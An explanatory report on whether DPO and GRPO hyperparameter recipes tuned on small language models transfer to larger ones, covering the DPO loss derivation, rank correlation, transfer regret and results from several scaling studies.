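# Do preference-optimization recipes tuned on small language models hold at larger scale?

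## What a recipe contains and what it means for it to hold at scale

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgements of which responses are better, such as a person's choice between two answers to the same prompt. It follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. A recipe is the full set of choices for the preference-optimization stage: the algorithm, its numerical settings (hyperparameters), the data, the saved model (checkpoint) from which training starts, and the length of training.

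No formula gives a good recipe in advance, so developers find one by trial. A team might have enough compute for several dozen trial runs on a model with 1 billion parameters (1B), but only three or four on the 70B model it plans to release. Teams usually run the trials on the small model, called the proxy, and then use the best recipe on the large one, called the target. The rest of this report is about whether the best recipe at 1B is still a good one at 70B.

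Tuning on a small model can save a lot of compute, but settings that don't suit the larger model can make it worse. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tried between 10 and 18 settings of one algorithm at each of five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. By their totals, a training run averaged about 23 GPU-hours for the 0.6B model and 165 for the 14B model. At 4B, the worst settings left the model performing below the SFT checkpoint it had started from.

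### The objective and the DPO loss

The classic method has two steps after SFT. The SFT model writes pairs of answers, people mark the one they prefer, and developers use those preferences to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually relate these rewards to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time.

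Next, developers train the language model itself, which the field calls the policy, to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the aim as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT checkpoint. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only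 near the kind of text it was trained on, and because a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a search for the policy that minimises the average of $\log\big(\pi / (\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})\big)$. Up to a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, between the policy and a reweighted copy of the reference model, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is the reweighted copy:

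$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward higher by 1. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy favours it by about 2.7 to 1, and at $\beta = 0.1$ by about 22,000 to 1. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so a beta means little without the scale of the reward that goes with it. The reference model's own probabilities also stand in the formula, which is one reason why the same beta may act differently on different models.

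Knowing the form of the solution does not make it easy to reach, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the sum. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is a probability of each human choice that depends on the policy and the reference model alone. Put the trainable policy in place of $\pi^{*}$, maximise the likelihood of the choices that people made, and the result is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one:

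$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO therefore doesn't need a separate reward model or new responses during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving most weight to pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order.

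Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that this loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so training can lower the loss while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Beta sets how far the ideal policy lies from the reference model, but it also multiplies the gradient and so scales each training step. Because the learning rate scales the steps too, the value of beta that looked best may change when the learning rate does.

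### What PPO and GRPO do differently

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are reinforcement-learning algorithms. In both, the policy generates new responses throughout training, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

PPO compares the actual reward with the reward predicted by a value function, a second network that is typically about as large as the policy. The actual reward minus the predicted reward is the advantage, and the update raises the probability of tokens (the word pieces that make up a response) with a positive advantage. A clipping rule limits this change. Once the new policy's probability for a token has moved more than a set fraction, often 20%, from the old policy's in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't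 improve the objective. The KL penalty is usually subtracted from the reward as $\beta(\log\pi - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

GRPO keeps the clipping and drops the value function. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty becomes a separate term in the loss. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right answers then get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no reward signal. The same prompts can therefore improve a strong model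 but fail to improve a weak one.

The source of the training data affects what a small-scale trial can measure. DPO runs at different model sizes can train on exactly the same pairs, but GRPO runs can't train on identical data because each model generates its own responses.

### The other settings

The learning rate scales every update to the model's weights. If it is too low, training ends before the model has changed much, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. Batch size is the number of pairs or prompts used for each update. A bigger batch makes each update less noisy but allows fewer updates from the same data. Epochs are passes through the data set. The number of updates is the number of examples times epochs, divided by batch size. When Mahadik and colleagues trained for one epoch on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, in batches of 128, the model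 received 469 updates. Their main data set, with 258,622 pairs, gave it about 2,000. The data mixture covers which prompts are in the set and in what proportions, which models wrote the responses, and who or what judged them.

Published recipes differ a good deal. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) lists one learning rate and one KL coefficient for all its GRPO runs, including those on a 32B model. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports using GRPO without a KL penalty.

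| | Mahadik and colleagues | *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* | *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | DPO | GRPO | GRPO |
| Learning rate | 1, 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁶ (grid common to all sizes) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Beta or KL coefficient | 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04 (grid common to all sizes) | 0.001 | 0 |
| Batch | 128 pairs | 256 prompts, 8 responses each | 32 prompts, 8 responses each |

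The values in the beta row are not comparable between DPO and GRPO. DPO applies beta inside the sigmoid, where it affects how the loss responds to every pair, whereas GRPO uses it to weight one term of the loss, which a run can omit.

### Four meanings of "it holds"

A developer who reports that a recipe tuned at 1B "held" at 70B could mean any of four things.

In the most literal sense, a setting holds at scale if its best value is the same for the small and large models. For example, if $2 \times 10^{-6}$ was the best learning rate for the small model, it would also be the best for the large one.

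A looser claim is that the best value changes with scale, but a rule predicts how. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large calls for twice the learning rate. In their pretraining runs, the best learning rate carried over with this rule but not without it. The same result can also be described as a value that stays nearly constant. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, observe that once a rule has been fitted, the setting can always be restated in rescaled units in which the best value hardly changes. A claim that a learning rate "stayed the same" therefore needs to specify the units.

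Neither claim makes sense for choices that are not numbers, such as whether to use DPO or GRPO, or which data set to train on. For those, the natural claim is that the options rank in the same order on the target as on the proxy, even if their scores change.

Last, the proxy's choice may be good enough, meaning that it scores close to the best the target could have reached. This is the claim that a team with a deadline needs, and it can be true even when the best value has moved, because performance is almost flat near a smooth optimum. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) formally separates two quantities for neural networks of growing width: the distance between the small model's best setting and the best setting in the limit of a very wide network, and the performance that a very wide network loses by using the small model's setting.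 If the optimum is bowl-shaped, the loss in performance shrinks as the square of the distance.

The bowl formed by plotting loss against learning rate can also change shape with model size. Kalra and Barkeshli track whether it flattens or sharpens as width grows, because in a sharpening bowl the same error in the learning rate raises the loss more at each larger size. Whether a setting is good enough also depends on how else the compute could have been used. Ghosh and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that searching on a small model and then doing one large run beats searching at a single size with the same compute only if the best setting's remaining distance from its limit shrinks faster than the square root of the remaining gap in the loss. All of this theory concerns training from scratch, whereas preference optimization starts with a model that has already been through pretraining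 and SFT, and its loss contains a reference model that changes with model size.

### Rank correlation and transfer regret

Two measures turn the claims about ordering and about good-enough choices into numbers. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, compares two orderings. Rank the $n$ settings at each size, take the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each setting, and, if there are no ties, compute

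$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^{2}}{n(n^{2}-1)}$$

It is 1 when the orderings agree fully, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Transfer regret looks only at the setting that the proxy would have picked. Mahadik and colleagues define it from scores at the target size:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the proxy's choice}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

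Zero means that the proxy picked the target's best tested setting, and 1 that it picked the worst.

The two can differ sharply. In this invented example, the scores are percentages of comparisons won against the SFT checkpoint, with ranks in brackets.

| Setting | Score at 1B | Score at 70B | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 (1st) | 51 (2nd) | 1 |
| B | 57 (2nd) | 60 (1st) | 1 |
| C | 54 (3rd) | 50 (3rd) | 0 |
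| D | 49 (4th) | 48 (4th) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$, which many people would consider good. But the 1B trials pick A, whose regret at 70B is $(60-51)/(60-48) = 0.75$, worse than the average of 0.65 for a setting drawn at random from the four. The two sizes disagree only on the order of the top two settings, but at 70B the gap between those two accounts for 9 of the 12 points between best and worst.

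A low correlation can also come with zero regret. If the order at 1B had been B, D, C, A, the correlation with 70B would drop to 0.2, but the regret would drop to zero because the proxy would have correctly ranked B first and misordered only the others.

Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on the worst setting tested. If the team added a fifth setting that ruined the 70B model and scored 10, the regret of A would fall from 0.75 to 0.18, although the team would still give up the same nine points. With few settings, a high correlation can also easily arise by chance. Two unrelated orderings of four items have a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

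Regret depends on the direction of transfer, but rank correlation does not. On an average of eleven benchmarks, Mahadik and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.23 between the 4B and 14B Qwen3 models over nine common settings. Using the 4B model's choice at 14B had a regret of 0.78, compared with 0.25 for the reverse. A developer who tunes on a small model and trains a large one needs the first regret figure, which can't be calculated from a correlation coefficient.

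### Three positions

Researchers disagree about which of these claims to rely on. Chen and colleagues think choices carry over, at least as rankings, if the proxy has the same model family and architecture as the target. Mahadik and colleagues hold that developers should retune at the target size and use another model's configuration only as the starting point for a small search. Work in the line of Mlodozeniec and colleagues supports a third position, that choices carry over once a rule has rescaled them for the new model size, batch size and training length. That team tuned a 50-million-parameter model and reused its settings in a pretraining run with about 600 times the compute.

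## The case that small-model tuning carries over

Developers tune on a small model to rule out settings that fail outright, such as a learning rate so high that training collapses, and to put the rest in roughly the right order. They don't expect to find the large model's exact optimum. Chen and colleagues build their search method on this idea.

Small proxies have precedents outside preference optimization. *αTransfer* (2026) cites DoReMi, which used a 280M model to set the data mixture for pretraining an 8B one, and also finds that the coefficients for merging several models into one carry over from small models to larger ones of the same family. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) proposes using compressed copies of a large model to reproduce faults in reinforcement learning with fewer resources. None of this work tests a preference-optimization recipe,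 but it makes small proxies reasonable to try.

### What cheap trials buy

The other half of the argument is that tuning with a small model is faster. Chen and colleagues found that a full trial of the 7B version of Qwen-2.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, took 8.80 hours. With a small proxy model and rules for stopping bad runs early, a trial took 0.59 hours on average. In 48 hours, a team could therefore run five full trials or about 80 of the shorter ones. If 5% of the settings in the search range are good, five random trials have a 23% chance of including at least one good setting, and 80 trials have a 98% chance.

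Finding a good setting only helps if the team can recognise it from the proxy's score. A simple model shows how well the two sizes have to agree. Suppose that the scores of random settings follow a joint normal distribution, with correlation $r$ between proxy and target. If a team tries $n$ settings on the proxy and picks the top one, its expected score on the target, in standard deviations above the average setting, is

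$$r \cdot m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about 1.16 for 5 draws and 2.43 for 80. Eighty proxy trials therefore beat five exact trials on the target if $r$ is above $1.16/2.43 \approx 0.48$.

That threshold is fairly low, but five full trials is also a weak search of a large model's settings. BOHB, a standard search method that gives every setting a short run and continues only the promising ones, took 2.20 hours per trial on the same 7B model, which allows about 22 trials in 48 hours. If those shortened trials were as accurate as full ones, the proxy search would need a correlation of at least 0.79 to beat them. So the argument that small-model trials use less compute is strongest when the alternative is almost no tuning on the target model.

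### A search on proxies of 0.5B to 1B

Chen and colleagues tested the idea with a method they call JF-HPO (joint fidelity hyperparameter optimization). They trained with GRPO and searched over six settings: the learning rate and its schedule, the clipping range, a cap on gradient size, the KL coefficient, and the number of responses per prompt. The same-family proxy models had 0.5B to 1B parameters.

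The search fits a statistical model that predicts accuracy from the settings and the number of training steps. It then picks the trial with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far per unit of expected run time. A run stops early if, for five steps in a row, its KL divergence grows by more than 15% or its reward drops by more than 10%. It also stops if the reward stays at zero. Settings that do well get longer runs, which resume from a saved checkpoint. The search uses the target model only at the full training length.

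The baseline was the default configuration recommended for VeRL, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. Random search and BOHB ran on the target itself, with the same 48-hour limit. The table gives average accuracy over GSM8K, the harder MATH set, and two multiple-choice tests, OpenBookQA and MMLU.

| Target | VeRL default | Random search | BOHB | JF-HPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
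| Llama-3.1 8B | 58.63 | 64.80 | 71.79 | 72.97 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75.92 | 77.58 | 78.13 | 79.65 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 81.19 | not run | not run | 82.85 |

JF-HPO had the best average on every model. This is good evidence that searching with a small proxy is worthwhile for a team that would otherwise use the default.

The JF-HPO results are weaker evidence that small and large models rank settings alike, because searching without a proxy achieved most of the same gain over the default. On Llama, JF-HPO improved on the default by 14.3 points and BOHB, which used no proxy, by 13.2. The default was also a weak baseline there, scoring 23% on MATH against 49% for both methods. On Qwen-2.5 7B, BOHB beat JF-HPO on MATH by 2.1 points. At 14B, the largest size tested, the only comparison is with the default, so nobody knows what tuning directly on that model would have achieved.

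Chen and colleagues also removed the parts of JF-HPO one at a time, on GSM8K with the 7B target. Accuracy fell from 88.17% to 86.88% without the proxy, to 86.35% without early stopping and to 84.84% without the saved checkpoints. Removing the proxy caused the smallest drop, 1.29 points, or 17 of about 1,320 test questions. The choice of questions alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.9 points.

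The most direct test of the ranking claim used only five configurations. Chen and colleagues drew them at random, trained Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 7B with each on GSM8K, and found a rank correlation of 0.90, which means the two models' rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair. Two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well one time in 24, so the result is probably not luck, but a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.99. The search range was also very wide, with learning rates from $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$, so random draws are likely to include some settings that are bad for any model and therefore easy to rank. A team near the end of its search has to choose among several good settings, which is harder.

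Chen and colleagues report transfer failures for the learning rate, which had the largest effect in their tests and is therefore the setting a team most needs the proxy for. Learning rates above $5 \times 10^{-6}$ could look promising on the proxy and then cause the larger model to overfit. Chen and colleagues call the KL coefficient more transferable than the learning rate or the clipping range because they found that the settings with the least effect on accuracy transferred best. That finding is close to true by definition. If accuracy hardly changes between a KL coefficient of 0.0005 and one of 0.005, any value in that range is good enough, whether or not it was tuned on the proxy.

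### Extrapolating a run to more compute

"Small scale" can also refer to a short run on the same model. The largest study of this kind is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8B model learning to solve maths problems. They tracked the pass rate, which is the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems with 16 attempts each, and fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

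$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches with unlimited compute, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ and $B$ describe efficiency. A recipe can therefore be better by reaching the same ceiling with less compute or by having a higher ceiling.

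Their final recipe, ScaleRL, followed the curve closely. A fit after 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run put the ceiling at 0.645. A fit to the full 100,000 hours gave 0.655, within the 0.02 margin they had estimated from three repeated runs.

The test was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. With the fitted values for that run ($B = 1.70$, $C_{\mathrm{mid}} = 10{,}909$ hours), the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours, and doubling the compute brought it to 98%. The predicted ceiling also depends heavily on the form of the curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to almost the same stretch, they got a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem.

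Later work casts doubt on estimating the ceiling, $A$, from a short run. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, argue that the S-curve flattens only after very long training, so a run that stops earlier can't reliably identify $A$. Their own runs, on chess puzzles, mostly stopped while the curve was still rising, and they fitted a straight line in the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two forms on Qwen3 models. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly, but they diverged when training continued to step 350. A run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, whereas a run on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts held up well on maths at nearly twice the compute, and less well on coding and planning tests. The objection is most serious for a team that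 stops early to save money. It applies less to the longest ScaleRL run, which had nearly flattened by the time of its forecast.

Khatri and colleagues also sorted the parts of a recipe by their effect on the curve. The loss function, batch size and permitted response length changed the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. How the loss was averaged over tokens and how advantages were normalised mostly changed efficiency. This matters for tuning because short trials favour efficient recipes. By the fitted curves, a run with batch size 512 had made 65% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, while one with batch size 2,048 had made only 15%. Yet the larger batch had the higher ceiling, 0.645 against 0.605. A team that compared the two after 4,000 hours would probably have picked the smaller batch, which does worse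 in a long run.

These effects also depended on the rest of the recipe. When the team started from the finished ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice at a time, nearly all the 8B runs had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. The precision fix made little difference here, although it had helped a lot in the earlier recipe.

The team then trained Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model that splits its parameters among 16 expert networks and uses only some of them for each token. ScaleRL trained stably on it and again followed its predicted curve, with a ceiling of 0.71. This supports carry-over, since a recipe developed at 8B worked on a much bigger model of a different design. But the precision fix helped again on Scout, so dropping it as redundant at 8B would have been a mistake. Results at 8B could also have misled a team using a loss called GSPO. Training with it sometimes diverged at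 both sizes, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8B runs but failed on Scout.

The curve predicts only how one recipe will do on one model with more compute, so it can't show whether a setting chosen on one model is best for another. Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws across model size to future work. Their runs used no KL penalty, so the runs provide no evidence about whether a KL coefficient carries over.

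### Predicting a 72B model from smaller ones

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, do extrapolate across model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B with GRPO on about 50,000 maths problems, repeating each configuration three times. Their measure is the test loss $L$, the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong, and they fitted

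$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $C$ the compute. The slope $k$ measures how quickly extra training reduces errors. It grows with model size but flattens towards $K_{\max}$.

With $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ estimated from the models up to 32B, the formula predicts a slope of about 0.12 for the 72B base model (the one without instruction tuning), so ten times the compute should cut its errors by about a quarter. For the 0.5B base model, the predicted cut is about 1%.

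The predicted lines look close to the measured ones, but Tan and colleagues don't give a percentage error for the 72B prediction. Their $R^2$ values of 0.994 to 0.995 measure how well the formula fits, not how far off the forecast was. Their fitted parameters allow a rough check, because they also made a second fit from the early part of each model's own training. At 72B, the two fits imply nearly identical slopes for the instruction-tuned models. For the base models, the slope predicted from smaller models is about 7% steeper against compute and 13% steeper against data. If the second fit includes the 72B runs, as it appears to, those gaps give some idea of the forecast error.

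They also predict less than a final score. Their formula describes how $k$ depends on model size but not how the intercept $E(N)$ does, and the intercept is needed to calculate how many problems the 72B model will solve. An alternative formula in their appendix does trace the whole 72B curve, but they set two of its parameters using the 72B model itself.

Every model trained with the same hyperparameters, including a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a KL coefficient of 0.001. One configuration therefore improved models across a 144-fold range of sizes, and the same held when the team repeated the experiment on Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B. This supports the modest claim that a sensible configuration can avoid hyperparameter values that work badly at larger scale. The experiments don't show whether $10^{-6}$ was the best learning rate at 72B, because the team didn't try another. The flattening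 of $k$ above 32B could be partly a tuning effect, if the fixed settings suited the largest model less well.

Tan and colleagues varied one setting, the number of responses per prompt, on 7B models. The best number rose with the compute budget, so a value chosen in short trials may be wrong for a long run even when the model stays the same.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers reinforcement learning in two game environments, not language models. It fits scaling laws to the best hyperparameters as well as to performance, and predicts both for training jobs with up to 100 times the compute. That result supports using small runs to predict the best setting for a larger run, which differs from copying the small-run setting unchanged.

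### When the reward comes from preferences

Chen, Khatri and Tan all used tasks with answers that a program can check. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the model's size, so the reward measures the same thing for proxy and target. A learned reward only approximates what people prefer, and a stronger policy may exploit its errors sooner. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test open-ended tasks such as creative writing, where the best hyperparameters may differ.

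In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters on creative writing. They used online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and a judge model picks the better one. The judge was either Answer-Only, which gives its verdict at once, or Thinking, which reasons first. A separate 32B judge, trained on story preferences inferred from Reddit votes, then rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess. The table shows how much higher the policy's best rating was with a 4B Answer-Only judge than with a 4B Thinking judge.

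| Policy size | Advantage of Answer-Only (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

A team that chose its judge with the 1.7B policy would have made the right choice for the 8B one. With the 0.6B policy, it would have leaned towards the Thinking judge, and its 8B policy would have scored about 300 points lower, which on the usual Elo scale means losing about 85% of comparisons. The interval at 0.6B includes zero, so the results at that size were too uncertain to rank the two judges. Chen and colleagues' proxies were about that small, although their rewards were less ambiguous.

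The best training length also changed with model size. With Thinking judges, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. The 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130, after which its rating fell. A developer who chose the training length on the 1.7B model and kept the last checkpoint at 8B would have trained far past the best checkpoint. With an Answer-Only judge, however, the 8B policy peaked at step 450, so this mistake would have depended on the choice of judge.

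These comparisons rely on the 32B judge, which is from the same model family as the others and also answers without reasoning, so it may favour policies trained by judges like itself. When the team had a different model compare stories from two pairs of 4B policies, the Answer-Only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the ranking. The intervals in the table also leave out variation from retraining each policy. Raychev and colleagues fitted the ratings to policy size and judge size only for runs they had already made, with no held-out larger model like Tan and colleagues' 72B.

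## The case for retuning at the target size

Many developers tune again at every model size instead of relying on small-model settings. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), which compares a new training objective with DPO, reports a separate grid search for each of four model sizes between 135M and 8B. *SmolTulu* (2024) adapts the DPO stage of *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe for Llama 3.1 models, to a smaller model. One version of the smaller model used a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-7}$ with batches of 12 pairs, whereas the 8B Tulu 3 model used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with batches of 128. The ratio of learning rate to batch size was therefore about 17 times as high for the smaller model.

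These choices suggest that developers expect the best settings to change with size, but they don't show how much a team loses by copying settings instead. Measuring that loss requires testing the same settings at every size and comparing the results. Mahadik and colleagues did this for DPO, and their results are the main evidence for retuning.

### The same nine settings at five sizes

Mahadik and colleagues started from the base versions of Qwen3 at 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B. They gave each model two epochs of SFT on about 1.9 million examples from Dolci, a public collection of post-training data made for the Olmo 3 models. Then they ran DPO for one epoch on Dolci's preference pairs. All the DPO runs used the same batch size, learning-rate schedule and random seed.

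The team ran DPO at every model size with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three betas (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They also added between one and nine settings at each size to cover the range that looked promising there, for a total of 70 runs. Only the nine shared settings allow a direct comparison between sizes.

They scored the finished models on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which a judge model compares the trained model's answers with those of another model: Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and an Elo rating. The other seven are static benchmarks, which cover maths, science, common sense, truthfulness and following instructions, and which a program can score. These scores have different units, so the team standardised them before averaging:

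$$Z_i = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{b=1}^{11} \frac{x_{i,b} - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

Here $x_{i,b}$ is the score of setting $i$ on benchmark $b$, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of that benchmark's scores across the settings. A benchmark where the settings' scores differ by half a point therefore counts as much as one where they differ by 30 points. The static benchmarks also carry seven elevenths of the weight. The team calculated a separate average for the four chat benchmarks.

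The best and worst of 16 DPO settings in a grid at 4B were about 295 Elo points apart. An Elo gap of $D$ corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$, so the best setting should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points, an expected win rate of 73.3%. If that gain belongs to the best setting, DPO with the worst setting left the model about 119 points below the checkpoint, and it should lose to the checkpoint about two times in three.

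### Rankings that reverse between 1.7B and 4B

The rank correlations over the nine shared settings divide the five models into two groups.

| Models compared | Chat benchmarks | All eleven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B with 1.7B | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 4B, 8B and 14B with each other | 0.48 to 0.82 | −0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.6B or 1.7B with 4B, 8B or 14B | −0.72 to −0.13 | −0.78 to −0.25 |

In all six comparisons between a model from the smaller group and one from the larger group, correlations were negative on both scores, so settings that did well on the small model tended to do badly on the large one. On all eleven benchmarks, results also correlated weakly among the larger models. The correlation between 8B and 14B was −0.02, although the 14B model has less than twice as many parameters as the 8B model.

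A reversal this strong sounds as if the small models were useless as proxies, but a single change could produce most of it. Suppose that learning rate mattered much more than beta, that a small model did best at $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and worst at $1 \times 10^{-6}$, and that a large model had the opposite order. If both models ranked the three betas identically within each learning rate, six of the nine settings would move by six places and the other three would stay where they were. The correlation would be

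$$1 - \frac{6 \times (6 \times 6^2)}{9 \times 80} = -0.8$$

which is close to the lowest correlations that Mahadik and colleagues found. A fourfold drop in the best learning rate is therefore enough to turn the ranking on this grid nearly upside down. The winning settings fit this explanation. On the all-benchmark score, the best shared learning rate was $4 \times 10^{-6}$ at 0.6B and 1.7B, $2 \times 10^{-6}$ at 4B and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ at 8B and 14B, always with a beta of 0.01.

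The grid's narrow range also helps explain why these results differ so much from those of Chen and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of 0.90 between Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 7B. Their learning rates spanned a factor of 200, which probably made some bad settings easy to rank, while the shared rates here span a factor of four. The two teams also used different algorithms and tasks, so range may not be the whole explanation. But a team that has already excluded the obvious failures is closer to the situation Mahadik and colleagues tested.

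### Why distance in size doesn't predict regret

On the all-benchmark score, a proxy closer in size to the target was not always safer. The best setting at 1.7B had a regret of 0.997 at 4B, which means it performed almost exactly as badly as the worst of the nine settings. A random choice among the nine would have an expected regret of at most 8/9, or 0.89, because one of them is the best. The best setting at 0.6B had a regret of 0 at 1.7B and only 0.287 at 8B, even though the jump from 0.6B to 8B is much larger than the one from 1.7B to 4B.

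Arranging the regrets by setting makes the pattern easier to understand. All the winning settings had a beta of 0.01, so the rows differ only in learning rate.

| Learning rate | Sizes where it won | Regret at 4B | Regret at 8B | Regret at 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8B, 14B | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4B | 0 | 0.222 | 0.784 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6B, 1.7B | 0.997 | 0.287 | not stated |

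The 0.6B and 1.7B models both do best at a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$, so tuning on either leads to the same regret at any target size. The 0.6B model is therefore no worse than the 1.7B model as a proxy for a 4B model, but the 4B model does very badly at that rate.

A formula makes the same point. Let $x$ be the logarithm of the learning rate, and suppose that the target's score falls away from its best value $S_T$ like a parabola, as $S_T - c_T(x - x_T)^2$. If the proxy's best value is $x_P$, the regret of using it on the target is

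$$\text{regret}_{P \to T} = \frac{c_T\,(x_P - x_T)^2}{R_T}$$

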